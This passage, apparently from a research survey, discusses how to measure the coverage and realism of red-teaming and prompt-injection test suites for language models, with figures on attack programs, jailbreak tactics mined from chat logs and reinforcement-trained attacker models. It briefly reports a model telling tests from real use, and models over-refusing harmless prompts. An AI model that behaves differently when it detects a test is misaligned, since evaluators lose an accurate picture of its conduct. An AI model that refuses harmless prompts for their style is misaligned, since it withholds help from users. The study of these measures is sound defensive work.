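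Counting vulnerable cells is a useful way to describe a model's weaknesses. Without any added defence, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests on one benchmark and found 96 vulnerable cells. The MELON defence lowered the success rate only to 51.0% but removed 18.8% of the vulnerable cells. PI-Guard lowered the success rate to 42.0% but removed only 12.5% of the cells. The success rate alone would have made MELON look almost useless. However, the difference between the defences may be partly chance, because an adaptive search finds somewhat different cells each time it runs.

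Counting successes is a poor way to describe the suite, though, because the count depends on the model's weakness as well as the suite's breadth. If a model withstood every attack, even the most thorough suite would have a coverage of zero. AutoPI's full search tried the same 34 techniques in both of its tests, and succeeded with 31 against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and nine against Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku test had fewer scenarios and a stricter labelling rule, which explains some of the drop, but Haiku was also much harder to attack.

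An empty cell doesn't prove that the model can withstand that kind of attack. AutoPI stops working on a scenario after its first success, so techniques near the end of its list get fewer chances. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 never appeared in a successful injection against Qwen3.6-35B, and Damianakis and Psounis note that some may be missing only because they came late in the list.

The simplest solution is to publish both the number of cells tried, which describes the suite, and the number of cells with a success, which describes the model. The vulnerability map in He et al. gives more detail by labelling each combination as confirmed, partial, failed or untested. A style grid could use the same four labels and show the number of attempts in each cell.

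### An audit of six existing datasets

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, audited six existing datasets for variety in wording, harmful intent and jailbreak tactics. They measured wording with Self-BLEU and several other word-based scores. For intent, they had GPT-4o mini sort the prompts into 100 categories, then calculated the entropy. For tactics, they used a method Jiang and colleagues had developed for tactics found in chat logs, and published how often the ten most common tactics occurred.

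The last three columns below are derived from their figures. The effective number of intents is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. Tactics per prompt is the sum of the shares of prompts that use each of the ten tactics.

| Dataset | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Normalised entropy of intents | Effective number of intents, out of 100 | Tactics per prompt |
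|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 0.13 | 0.78 | 37 | 1.45 |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 0.76 | 34 | 1.81 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.04 | 0.83 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.06 | 0.79 | 38 | 1.62 |
| WildBreak | 0.05 | 0.83 | 45 | 2.78 |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 0.84 | 47 | 1.25 |

A normalised entropy of about 0.8 means that the intents are as concentrated as if more than half of the 100 categories were empty. Varied wording doesn't imply varied tactics. HH-RLHF ties for the best Self-BLEU but has the fewest tactics per prompt, about a third as many as WildBreak.

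Counting filled cells would have missed this difference. All ten tactics occur in all six datasets, so every dataset would score ten out of ten, even though one of the tactics appears in only 1% of HH-RLHF prompts.

The audit has no axis for style or tone. Wu and colleagues built their own dataset by having a language model write requests in the voice of invented characters, such as a cunning politician who writes formally, but they counted the resulting variety as variety in wording. Their figures can't show whether any of the six datasets contains slang, dialect or frightened requests.

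### Choosing the categories

A grid can only reveal gaps in the categories its makers thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 210 existing benchmarks concentrate heavily on some types of risk, and recommends that benchmark makers state which risks they leave out. The makers of a style grid could do the same with a sentence such as "This suite contains no regional dialects and no messages from children."

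The number of categories matters as much as their content. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories an attack program reaches. Attack programs quickly cover a list that short, as the results for AutoPI and two rivals show. The table gives the percentage of categories in which each program succeeded at least once against Qwen3.6-35B.

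| Attack program | 6 classes | 34 techniques | 132 sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 100 | 91 | 59 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65 | 36 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 62 | 29 |

The three programs look equally broad when scored on six categories, but on a list of 132, AutoPI covers twice as many as Climbing the Hill. A coverage figure therefore means little without the number of categories, and two suites are comparable only if they are scored with the same list.

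### Labelling the prompts

Dataset makers should label the finished text rather than rely on the style they requested, because a language model asked for a panicked prompt may not write one. AutoPI's search, for example, asks a language model to write each injection with a particular sub-technique. Among 132 successful injections from this search, only 73% contained the requested sub-technique, and 85% belonged to the right class.

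Labellers make mistakes too, and a single mistake can make an empty cell look covered. Suppose a suite of 200 prompts contains no slang, and a labeller has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each one as slang. There is then an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one prompt gets the label and the suite counts as covering slang. Makers can guard against this by having a person confirm the label whenever a cell contains only one or two prompts.

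Damianakis and Psounis had three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection, and kept a label if at least two calls gave it. On average, 84% of the sub-techniques given by either of two calls were given by both, as were 96% of the classes. This is good agreement, but three calls to one model may share mistakes. In a check on 64 texts, 89% of the sub-techniques that a single call reported were correct, and a call found 87% of those present. One of the researchers produced the correct answers by settling the labels on which trial calls had disagreed, so the check would have missed errors that all the calls shared.

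A safety filter also blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls. As a result, 10% of the scenarios in which PIMiner had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B dropped out of the count, compared with less than 1% for AutoPI. Makers of other red-teaming suites could easily have the same problem, since filters probably block the more extreme prompts.

Many prompts mix styles. A message can be panicked, misspelled and full of slang at once. Allowing only one style label per prompt loses information, but if labellers can choose several, one prompt can fill several cells, and when it gets a harmful answer, nobody can tell which style was responsible. The styles' shares also add up to more than 100%, so the Gini-Simpson and entropy formulas no longer work unless each prompt's weight is divided among its labels.

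Mixing also affects comparisons between suites. Injections from AutoPI's search had 2.1 sub-technique labels on average, while those from rival programs had five or six, so each rival success could fill more cells. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared the sets of labels directly, using the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (labels that both prompts have ÷ labels that either prompt has).

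The mean distance between two successes was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. This measure has the opposite bias, because short sets of labels are less likely to overlap.

### Scoring a suite with the list that guided it

If a team writes prompts to cover a list of 12 styles, then uses the same list to compare its suite with other people's, its own suite will probably score highest, even if the others contain many styles that are not on the list. The comparison is circular because the score mostly shows that the team followed its plan.

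AutoPI faces this problem because its search and its scoring use the same taxonomy, which Damianakis and Psounis wrote. They took three precautions. They showed the labelling model only the text of each injection, not which program had written it. They compared the programs using equal numbers of successes. They measured diversity with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy, after replacing each injection's goal with placeholders so that differences in topic would count for less.

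Only the embedding check addresses the circularity directly, and its results were mixed. AutoPI and PIMiner were almost level under one embedding model (mean distances of 0.47 and 0.45, and the same Vendi score), but PIMiner's injections were more diverse on both measures under another. AutoPI led under both models without the scenarios that a standard fixed attack could already break. These results support the claim that AutoPI finds varied attacks, but not the size of its lead over PIMiner in technique coverage (31 to 22).

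Wu and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. While building their dataset, they removed prompts whose BLEU similarity to earlier ones was too high, then compared the finished dataset with others on Self-BLEU. Their comparison of harmful intent was better because they repeated it with two lists that other researchers had written, and their dataset still had the most even spread. A team with its own style list could do the same by having outsiders write a second list without seeing the first.

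### Comparing suites of different sizes

Larger suites tend to contain more styles simply because they have more prompts. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. Their solution, called rarefaction, is to calculate how many species the large sample would contain if it were as small as the other. For a suite of n prompts,

expected styles in m prompts = sum over styles of (1 − chance that m random prompts all miss that style).

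The invented suite of 20 prompts has four styles. Five prompts drawn from it at random would almost always include a plain one and would include each of the other three styles 45% of the time, for an average of 2.3 styles. A different suite with five prompts in three styles has fewer styles in total, but more than the larger suite would average with five prompts.

Damianakis and Psounis did this calculation for techniques by averaging over random subsets of each program's successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

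The order reverses at smaller sample sizes. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, and AutoPI led only from about 60 successes. PIMiner's injections combine more techniques, so a few of them cover many techniques, but further successes mostly repeat the same ones. Comparing results at a single sample size can therefore be misleading, and it's better to show a range of sizes.

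The usual formula also underestimates entropy in small samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this when they sorted repeated answers from language models by meaning, and attributed it partly to the formula ignoring meanings that hadn't appeared yet. A small suite will likewise tend to look less varied than the source of its prompts.

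### Estimating the styles nobody has seen

If labellers describe styles in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list, they can record new styles, and the rare ones help estimate how many more are missing. A sample in which many styles occur only once is probably far from complete.

The Good-Turing estimate puts this idea into numbers. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes. If f1 is the number of styles that occur exactly once among n prompts, then

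estimated coverage = 1 − f1 ÷ n.

To see why, suppose we remove one prompt from the suite. Its style is missing from the remaining prompts only if that style occurred exactly once, which is true of f1 of the n prompts. The next prompt from the same source should therefore have a new style about f1/n of the time.

Suppose 200 prompts contain 40 styles, of which 18 occur once and nine occur twice. The estimated coverage is 1 − 18 ÷ 200 = 0.91, so about 9% of further prompts should be in a style outside those 40.

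This coverage is a share of prompts, not of styles. To estimate the number of styles, ecologists often use the Chao1 estimate, which also needs f2, the number that occur exactly twice:

estimated total = styles seen + f1² ÷ (2 × f2).

In the example, this gives 40 + 324 ÷ 18 = 58 styles. Nearly a third of the styles would be missing, even though the missing ones account for only 9% of what the source produces. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing methods to the conditions that deployed machine-learning systems meet, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound, so the true total may well be higher than 58.

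McCabe and colleagues describe another way to estimate the total, by dividing the number of styles seen by the estimated coverage. Here it gives only 44 styles. This method works if all styles are equally common, but a sample mostly misses rare styles, so the estimate will usually be too low.

All these estimates are rough with 200 prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a worst-case guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. At 95% confidence, the margin for 200 prompts is ±0.36, so the true coverage could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 10,000 prompts. A standard approximation gives a much narrower range for the same 200 prompts, from about 0.85 to 0.97.

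Decisions about labels can change the result more than the choice of formula. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping texts too finely increases the number that occur only once, which raises the estimate of what is missing. If one labeller writes "frightened" and another writes "scared", they may turn one style into two rare ones. Labelling errors have the same effect. Suppose six of the 18 styles that occur once in the example are mistakes, and those prompts belong to common styles. The number of styles seen falls to 34 and f1 to 12. Estimated coverage rises only slightly, to 0.94, but the estimated total drops from 58 styles to 42.

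### From software bugs to red teaming

Software testers have used these estimates for years. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find bugs. Each input corresponds to an animal an ecologist catches, and each behaviour it triggers to a species. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, f1 ÷ n estimates the chance that its next input triggers a new behaviour, such as a bug.

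Böhme's method assumes that the fuzzer's chance of triggering each behaviour stays much the same. Many fuzzers break this assumption by learning from earlier inputs. In one run, a popular fuzzer reached 70.5% of a program's code after ten minutes. A related ecological formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3% because it had adapted. Predictions made after an hour or more were nearly all within half a percentage point. Böhme also warns that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce.

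*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to reports from people who test software before its release. The paper calls it an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect, but it's an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples.

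Their method also fails on a list that has been reduced to one entry per defect, because the estimate depends on repeats. Red-teaming suites are often reduced in this way. If the makers delete near-duplicates until every style occurs only once, the estimated coverage is zero, however many styles the suite includes.

It is just as easy to overestimate coverage. Panda and Rai reworded each of their 512 seed requests in the same eleven tones, so no tone occurred only once. Estimated coverage would therefore be 100%, as it would be if they had used only two tones. The estimate assumes that chance determined which styles appeared, but Panda and Rai chose them.

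Attacker models that learn from their successes cause another problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which prompts for the same harmful behaviour became 37% to 39% less varied by round 12, while attacks succeeded more often than at the start. The attacker's mix of strategies also shifted towards hypothetical questions. Changes in prompt length explain some of the fall in variety, but the shift in strategies alone breaks the assumption that the chances stay fixed.

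Narrowing of this kind can make coverage appear to improve. Suppose an attacker model writes the 200 prompts in the earlier example, then writes 800 more in one style it has already used more than once. The number of styles that occur once is still 18, but n is now 1,000, so estimated coverage rises from 0.91 to 0.98. That is a fair estimate of how often this attacker's next prompt will be in a style already seen, but the extra prompts added no new styles, and other attackers may write very differently.

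Nobody seems to have published either estimate for the styles in a red-teaming suite. The nearest work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), estimates the chance that an AI system's next session will contain a new kind of failure. Its method produces an upper limit on that chance, which testers can check after every session until it is low enough to stop. An ordinary confidence limit becomes unreliable when used this way.

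Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified failures in these sessions, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. Drawing sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to show that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a fairly weak guarantee. Having a model label most of the sessions reduced the number that needed a fully reliable label to 896 but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

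The same method could work for style if testers drew prompts at random from what users write. They could draw some kinds of prompts more often than others and correct for this with weights. For example, if they drew panicked messages at ten times the rate users send them, they could give each one a tenth of the weight. But they would need to know the chance of selecting each kind of message, and that chance would have to be above zero for every kind users send. Test suites written by hand or produced by an adaptive attacker normally meet neither condition.

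Li and colleagues note that their limit applies to how often unseen failures occur, regardless of how much damage they do. Even a valid estimate therefore helps little against an attacker who seeks out a rare style.

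## Comparing a suite with what real users write

A style grid can include styles that hardly anyone uses and omit ones that thousands of people use every day. Chat logs are the natural check because they record how people word requests when they aren't writing test prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls the difference between the population a test is written for and the population a system serves a "threat-model coverage gap". Testers can't detect that gap from a suite's own results.

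In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024, and found that very few contain natural conversations between users and models. People wrote 70 of the datasets by hand, but most of those people were the researchers publishing the dataset. Another 26 consist of filled-in templates, and 21 of the 102 released since 2023 consist entirely of model-generated text. Reuse spreads the problem, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones. Röttger and colleagues also warn that researchers' growing interest in jailbreaks leads them to neglect vulnerable people who mean no harm.

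### Looking for matches in both directions

To compare a suite with a log, testers collect the adversarial prompts in the log, label or embed both sets of prompts, and look for matches. A match can be a shared style label or an embedding distance below some limit. Testers can then calculate two shares:

share of real prompts covered = real prompts with a match in the suite ÷ all real prompts

share of the suite that resembles nothing real = suite prompts with no match in the log ÷ all suite prompts.

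Suppose the pancake company has a log of 100 messages, of which 94 are plain, two formal, two panicked and two in slang. A suite of eight plain prompts covers 94% of the log, and all eight prompts resemble messages in it. Another suite has one prompt in each of the four styles and four sonnets. It covers 100% of the log, but half its prompts resemble nothing in it. The plain suite scores well on both measures despite including only one of the four styles, so testers who want to find failures should count the styles covered as well as the messages. They may also want to keep the sonnets, since the poetry experiment showed that unrealistic prompts can expose weaknesses.

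When embeddings are used to compare a suite with real messages, the share of messages that have a match depends on the distance limit, and ordinary embeddings mostly match topic rather than style or tone. Splitting the log at random gives a reference point. If only 70% of the messages in one half have a match in a sample from the other half, a suite the same size as that sample that matches 65% covers the log almost as well as real messages would.

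Average similarity is a poor substitute for counting matches. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from websites where people try out and compare chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and only 0.055 to the real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, which is surely right, but the averages could be much the same even if every benchmark prompt had a close match in the log. Real queries cover so many subjects that most of them would still be unlike any given prompt.

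Kaur also points out that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks.

### Guessing where a prompt came from

Testers can also train a classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the suite or the log. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means that the classifier can't tell them apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) used a classifier to tell seven conversation datasets apart. They hid the chatbots' replies and removed obvious markers, such as the placeholders that replace names. The classifier picked the right dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.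 It did best on HH-RLHF, for which paid workers wrote the messages, identifying 86.0% of its conversations. This suggests that prompts written to order may be recognisably different from what real users write, although the workers' instructions probably affected their topics as well as their style.

Suh and Chang then chose subsets of three pairs of datasets so that both datasets in each pair had the same mix of topics, tasks, types of follow-up and conversation lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A suite could therefore match a log on every axis of a grid and still read differently. Style may explain some of the remaining difference, but Suh and Chang didn't test this by matching the datasets on style.

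The classifier could also tell two real sources apart, distinguishing LMSYS-Chat-1M from WildChat 78.7% of the time. WildChat is a log of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. If a classifier can tell a suite from WildChat 79% of the time, the suite is about as distinguishable from WildChat as another real log would be.

People can make the same guesses, as in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), where annotators tried to tell 50 real customer-service conversations from 50 simulated ones. Language models can do it too, and their guesses matter because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test conversations as tests,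 but only 5.38% of those from ChatGPT users. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, and the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A suite of harmful requests might be harder to spot, but its makers could easily run the same check.

### Tactics mined from chat logs

The main attempt to compare safety datasets with real attacks is *WildTeaming at Scale*, by Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024). They took single-message conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer.

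Jiang and colleagues read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it, and described any new tactics it found. The researchers grouped the resulting 105,438 mentions of tactics into 5,688 clusters, putting those with similar definitions together. The tactics include styles, such as humour, as well as formatting and context tricks. The table compares the logs with some of the other sources they analysed.

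| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Tactic mentions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
| DAN, a jailbreak collection | 666 | 6.57 | 4,378 | 510 |
| PAIR, an automated attack | 400 | 4.64 | 1,854 | 162 |
| HH-RLHF, safety training | 500 | 1.77 | 884 | 66 |
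| Safety-Tuned Llamas, safety training | 500 | 1.82 | 911 | 66 |
| Safe-RLHF, safety training | 500 | 2.07 | 1,034 | 84 |

The cluster totals for the logs (5,688) and the safety-training samples (66 to 84) aren't comparable without rarefaction, because the logs contributed 34 times as many prompts as each sample. The smaller sources in the table allow a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the safety-training sets are narrow. PAIR's 400 prompts produced about twice as many clusters as any of the 500-prompt samples, and DAN's 666 prompts produced at least six times as many.

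The average number of tactics per prompt doesn't automatically rise with sample size, so it is safer to compare between samples of different sizes. The log prompts average 6.26 tactics, at least three times as many as the safety-training samples. They are therefore more elaborate, but not necessarily more varied, because the average would still be six if every user had pasted the same six-tactic template.

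Jiang and colleagues' selection of prompts probably explains part of the difference, because it left out the plain requests that Tulu2-7B refused. Wu and colleagues counted only the ten most common tactics in their audit, and found an average of 1.25 per prompt in WildChat and 1.62 in Safe-RLHF. Whether real prompts look more elaborate than a training set therefore depends heavily on which real prompts researchers choose and which tactics they count.

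The cluster totals also show how different the two logs are. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters, WildChat has 3,903, and the two combined have 5,688. If the grouping was the same each time, only 741 clusters occur in both, so a suite that reproduced every tactic in WildChat would miss about 70% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some clusters may be labelling errors or near-duplicates, but one log is clearly not a complete list of what users try.

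### From real tactics to synthetic prompts

Jiang and colleagues used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests, and GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, reworded them using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Röttger and colleagues cite WildJailbreak as an example of evaluation based on real user prompts, but only the tactics come from users, and a random combination of seven may not resemble anything a person would send.

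The dataset also includes harmless prompts in the same elaborate styles, which proved essential. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different parts of WildJailbreak, along with general instructions, and tested them on new prompts made the same way.

| Safety-training prompts | Attack success rate, elaborate harmful prompts (%) | Refusals, elaborate harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
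| None | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmful only, plain and elaborate | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The model trained only on harmful prompts had learned to refuse prompts for their style as well as their harm. Testing it with harmful prompts alone would have made it look like the best of the four. The model trained on plain prompts still answered most harmful requests written in an elaborate style. The full dataset's results are somewhat inflated, since the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. But training on it also cut the attack success rate on the separate DAN collection from 66.0% to 14.0%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the dataset's own prompts.

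### What chat logs leave out

Each step in Jiang and colleagues' selection removes some styles. A moderation filter detects toxic content, so it can miss a polite jailbreak. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for hostile or coercive wording. The filter had flagged only 38.6% of the messages they found. Many of the unflagged messages were false alarms from the search, but 82% of the jailbreak matches that were checked were correct, and jailbreak wording often contains nothing toxic. Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by including conversations in which the filter flagged only the reply.

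Keeping only prompts that worked on Tulu2-7B removes failed attacks, including any that were too hard for a small model to understand, such as some encoded prompts. Using only single-message conversations removes attacks that build up gradually. The 16,854 prompts are therefore a good source of tactics, but they can't show how common each tactic is among harmful requests.

Repeated templates distort the frequencies further. Zeng, Hasan and He found 6,403 messages with jailbreak wording but only 2,199 different texts among them, and one template accounted for 191 messages. Testers estimating a failure rate should keep the repeats because users sent them, but one copy of each is enough for a list of styles.

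The people in the logs are also an unusual group, and many of them aren't attackers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a manual check of three conversation collections, in which most of the sampled users were doing things like asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do. Even within one log, behaviour varies with the chatbot. Zeng, Hasan and He report that the share of conversations with harassing messages ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5. Most of the variation was already present in users' first messages, so it can't be a reaction to the chatbot's replies. A log's mix of tones therefore depends partly on which chatbots it includes.

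WildChat is also unusual in its users and their requests. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. By September 2024, 55.3% of the tasks in WildChat were requests to generate text, compared with 11.6% in Copilot. WildChat's later months also contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, which look more like the output of automated programs than like conversation.

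The public version of the newest WildChat release is especially unsuitable for studying attacks because it lacks many of the conversations a red team most needs. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its makers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from the full version, leaving 3.20 million.

Logs also go out of date. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023, and people's attacks were aimed at the models of that time. ShareChat, from Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), is more recent, with 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that users had with five commercial chatbots and made public through shared links. Yan and colleagues argue that this avoids a bias in logs like WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would see their messages. But people probably don't publish their most harmful requests.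 OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### A fidelity score based on perplexity

Researchers can put a number on fidelity by measuring how surprising a suite's prompts are to a model of real users. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, did this at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. They tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. They then measured its perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict:

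perplexity = exp(− average over words of ln(probability of the word, given the words before it)).

In practice the model predicts pieces of words. If it gave three successive words probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the perplexity would be about 21.5, as if it had been choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely words each time. The fidelity score is a ratio:

fidelity = average over harm categories of (perplexity of real prompts ÷ perplexity of attack prompts).

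For example, if real prompts had a perplexity of 38 and attack prompts had a perplexity of 80, fidelity would be 38/80, or 0.475. Hu and colleagues' basic method got that score, so its prompts had roughly 2.1 times the perplexity of real ones.

They also tuned the attacker model, Gemma 3 27B, to improve its success, diversity or fidelity. The table shows the results against Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counted as successful only if all five sampled answers were unsafe. Diversity is the number of topic clusters in up to 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the harm categories.

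| Attacker model | Attack success rate (%) | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.1 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untuned, steered towards real prompts | 12.6 | 176 | 0.498 |
| Tuned for success | 56.2 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Tuned for success and diversity | 52.5 | 346 | 0.436 |
| Tuned for success and fidelity | 50.9 | 169 | 0.553 |
| Tuned for all three | 48.4 | 321 | 0.506 |

Steering the untuned attacker towards real prompts reduced its success by 40% for a small gain in fidelity. Among the tuned attackers, the one that succeeded most often had the lowest fidelity, and the one with the highest fidelity had the lowest diversity. The attacker tuned for all three goals beat the untuned one on every measure but came first on none, so anyone choosing an attacker still has to decide which goal matters most.

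The fidelity score is seriously flawed as a measure of style because predictable text scores higher. Suppose the pancake company's plain messages have a perplexity of 30, formal ones 40, and panicked and slang ones 120 each. If all messages are equally long, the whole log has a perplexity of about 32. A suite of only plain prompts would have a fidelity of 1.06, which would make it seem more realistic than the real messages. A suite with equal numbers of all four styles would score 0.49, about the same as Hu and colleagues' untuned attacker. Raising fidelity could therefore mean removing the rare styles that a red team needs.

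Perplexity is also a poor measure of tone. A polite request and a hostile one can be equally predictable, so a suite with no hostile prompts could get the same score as one with a realistic number. Comparing the *distribution* of perplexities would at least expose a suite whose prompts are all equally predictable, but testers would still need labels to identify which tones are missing.

The choice of log also affects the score. ShareGPT mostly contains ordinary requests, so GPT-2 may assign an attack a low probability because of its topic. Testers could check this by scoring real harmful prompts, such as those Jiang and colleagues collected. If these also scored about 0.475, the untuned attacker's prompts would be about as predictable as real attacks. This check only works if GPT-2 was not tuned on the same real prompts. Otherwise, they would be too easy to predict, and every suite would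 look less realistic by comparison.

### OpenAI's tests with real traffic

AI companies can build tests from their own logs, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document describing its safety tests, says that OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because models had become nearly perfect on an older set of harmful requests. OpenAI described the conversations in the new test as representative of production data. The later card for GPT-5.6 says that OpenAI built this kind of test around difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A suite of real prompts can therefore still be unrepresentative if they are chosen for difficulty.

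Williams and colleagues measured how much this selection matters. They drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept everything that came before each message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

For types of harmful content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Real prompts chosen because they had caused problems before were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so the difference is good evidence that a suite meant to estimate failure rates needs a realistic mix of prompts as well as realistic wording.

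The forecasts had some large errors even though the sample of prompts was realistic. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test setup and the real ChatGPT, and suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with a different system from the one that serves users.

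Researchers outside OpenAI can instead use WildChat, an old public log of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. WildChat is therefore useful for rough estimates, despite its age and biases.

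Random samples are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations likely to contain failures and weighting the results, the same remedy as for rare styles.

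## Suites written by attacker models

Chat logs contain few harmful requests in rare styles, so many teams have attacker models write the missing prompts. A model can write thousands of them in an afternoon, but if its only reward is a successful attack, it tends to settle on a few kinds of prompt and repeat them. Several training methods counter this, and most make the prompts more varied by some measure, but there is much weaker evidence that a reader would find more styles in them.

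### Why an attacker repeats itself

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely. If an attacker model earns a reward only for success, training pushes up

average success = sum over styles of (share of prompts in that style) × (success rate in that style).

If panicked prompts succeed 30% of the time and slang prompts 25%, an even mix succeeds only 27.5% of the time. Training therefore favours dropping slang, although a tester would want to know about both weaknesses. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that training also gives the attacker no incentive to look for a third style. Once a few prompts work, training reinforces them, and the attacker never tries others that would work equally well.

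Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, mainly to stop the attacker from writing gibberish. Let β be the strength of the penalty. If all prompts in a style succeed equally often, the attacker that scores best has

share of a style ∝ (original share) × exp(success rate ÷ β).

If panicked and slang prompts start out equally common, a β of 0.05 leaves about 27 slang prompts for every 73 panicked ones. A β of 0.005 leaves one slang prompt for every 22,000 panicked ones. A stronger penalty (a larger β) preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a model whose prompts mostly fail. Hong and colleagues tried several strengths, and none gave both variety and success. Making the attacker's choice of words more random helped only a little.

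### Three runs that measured the narrowing

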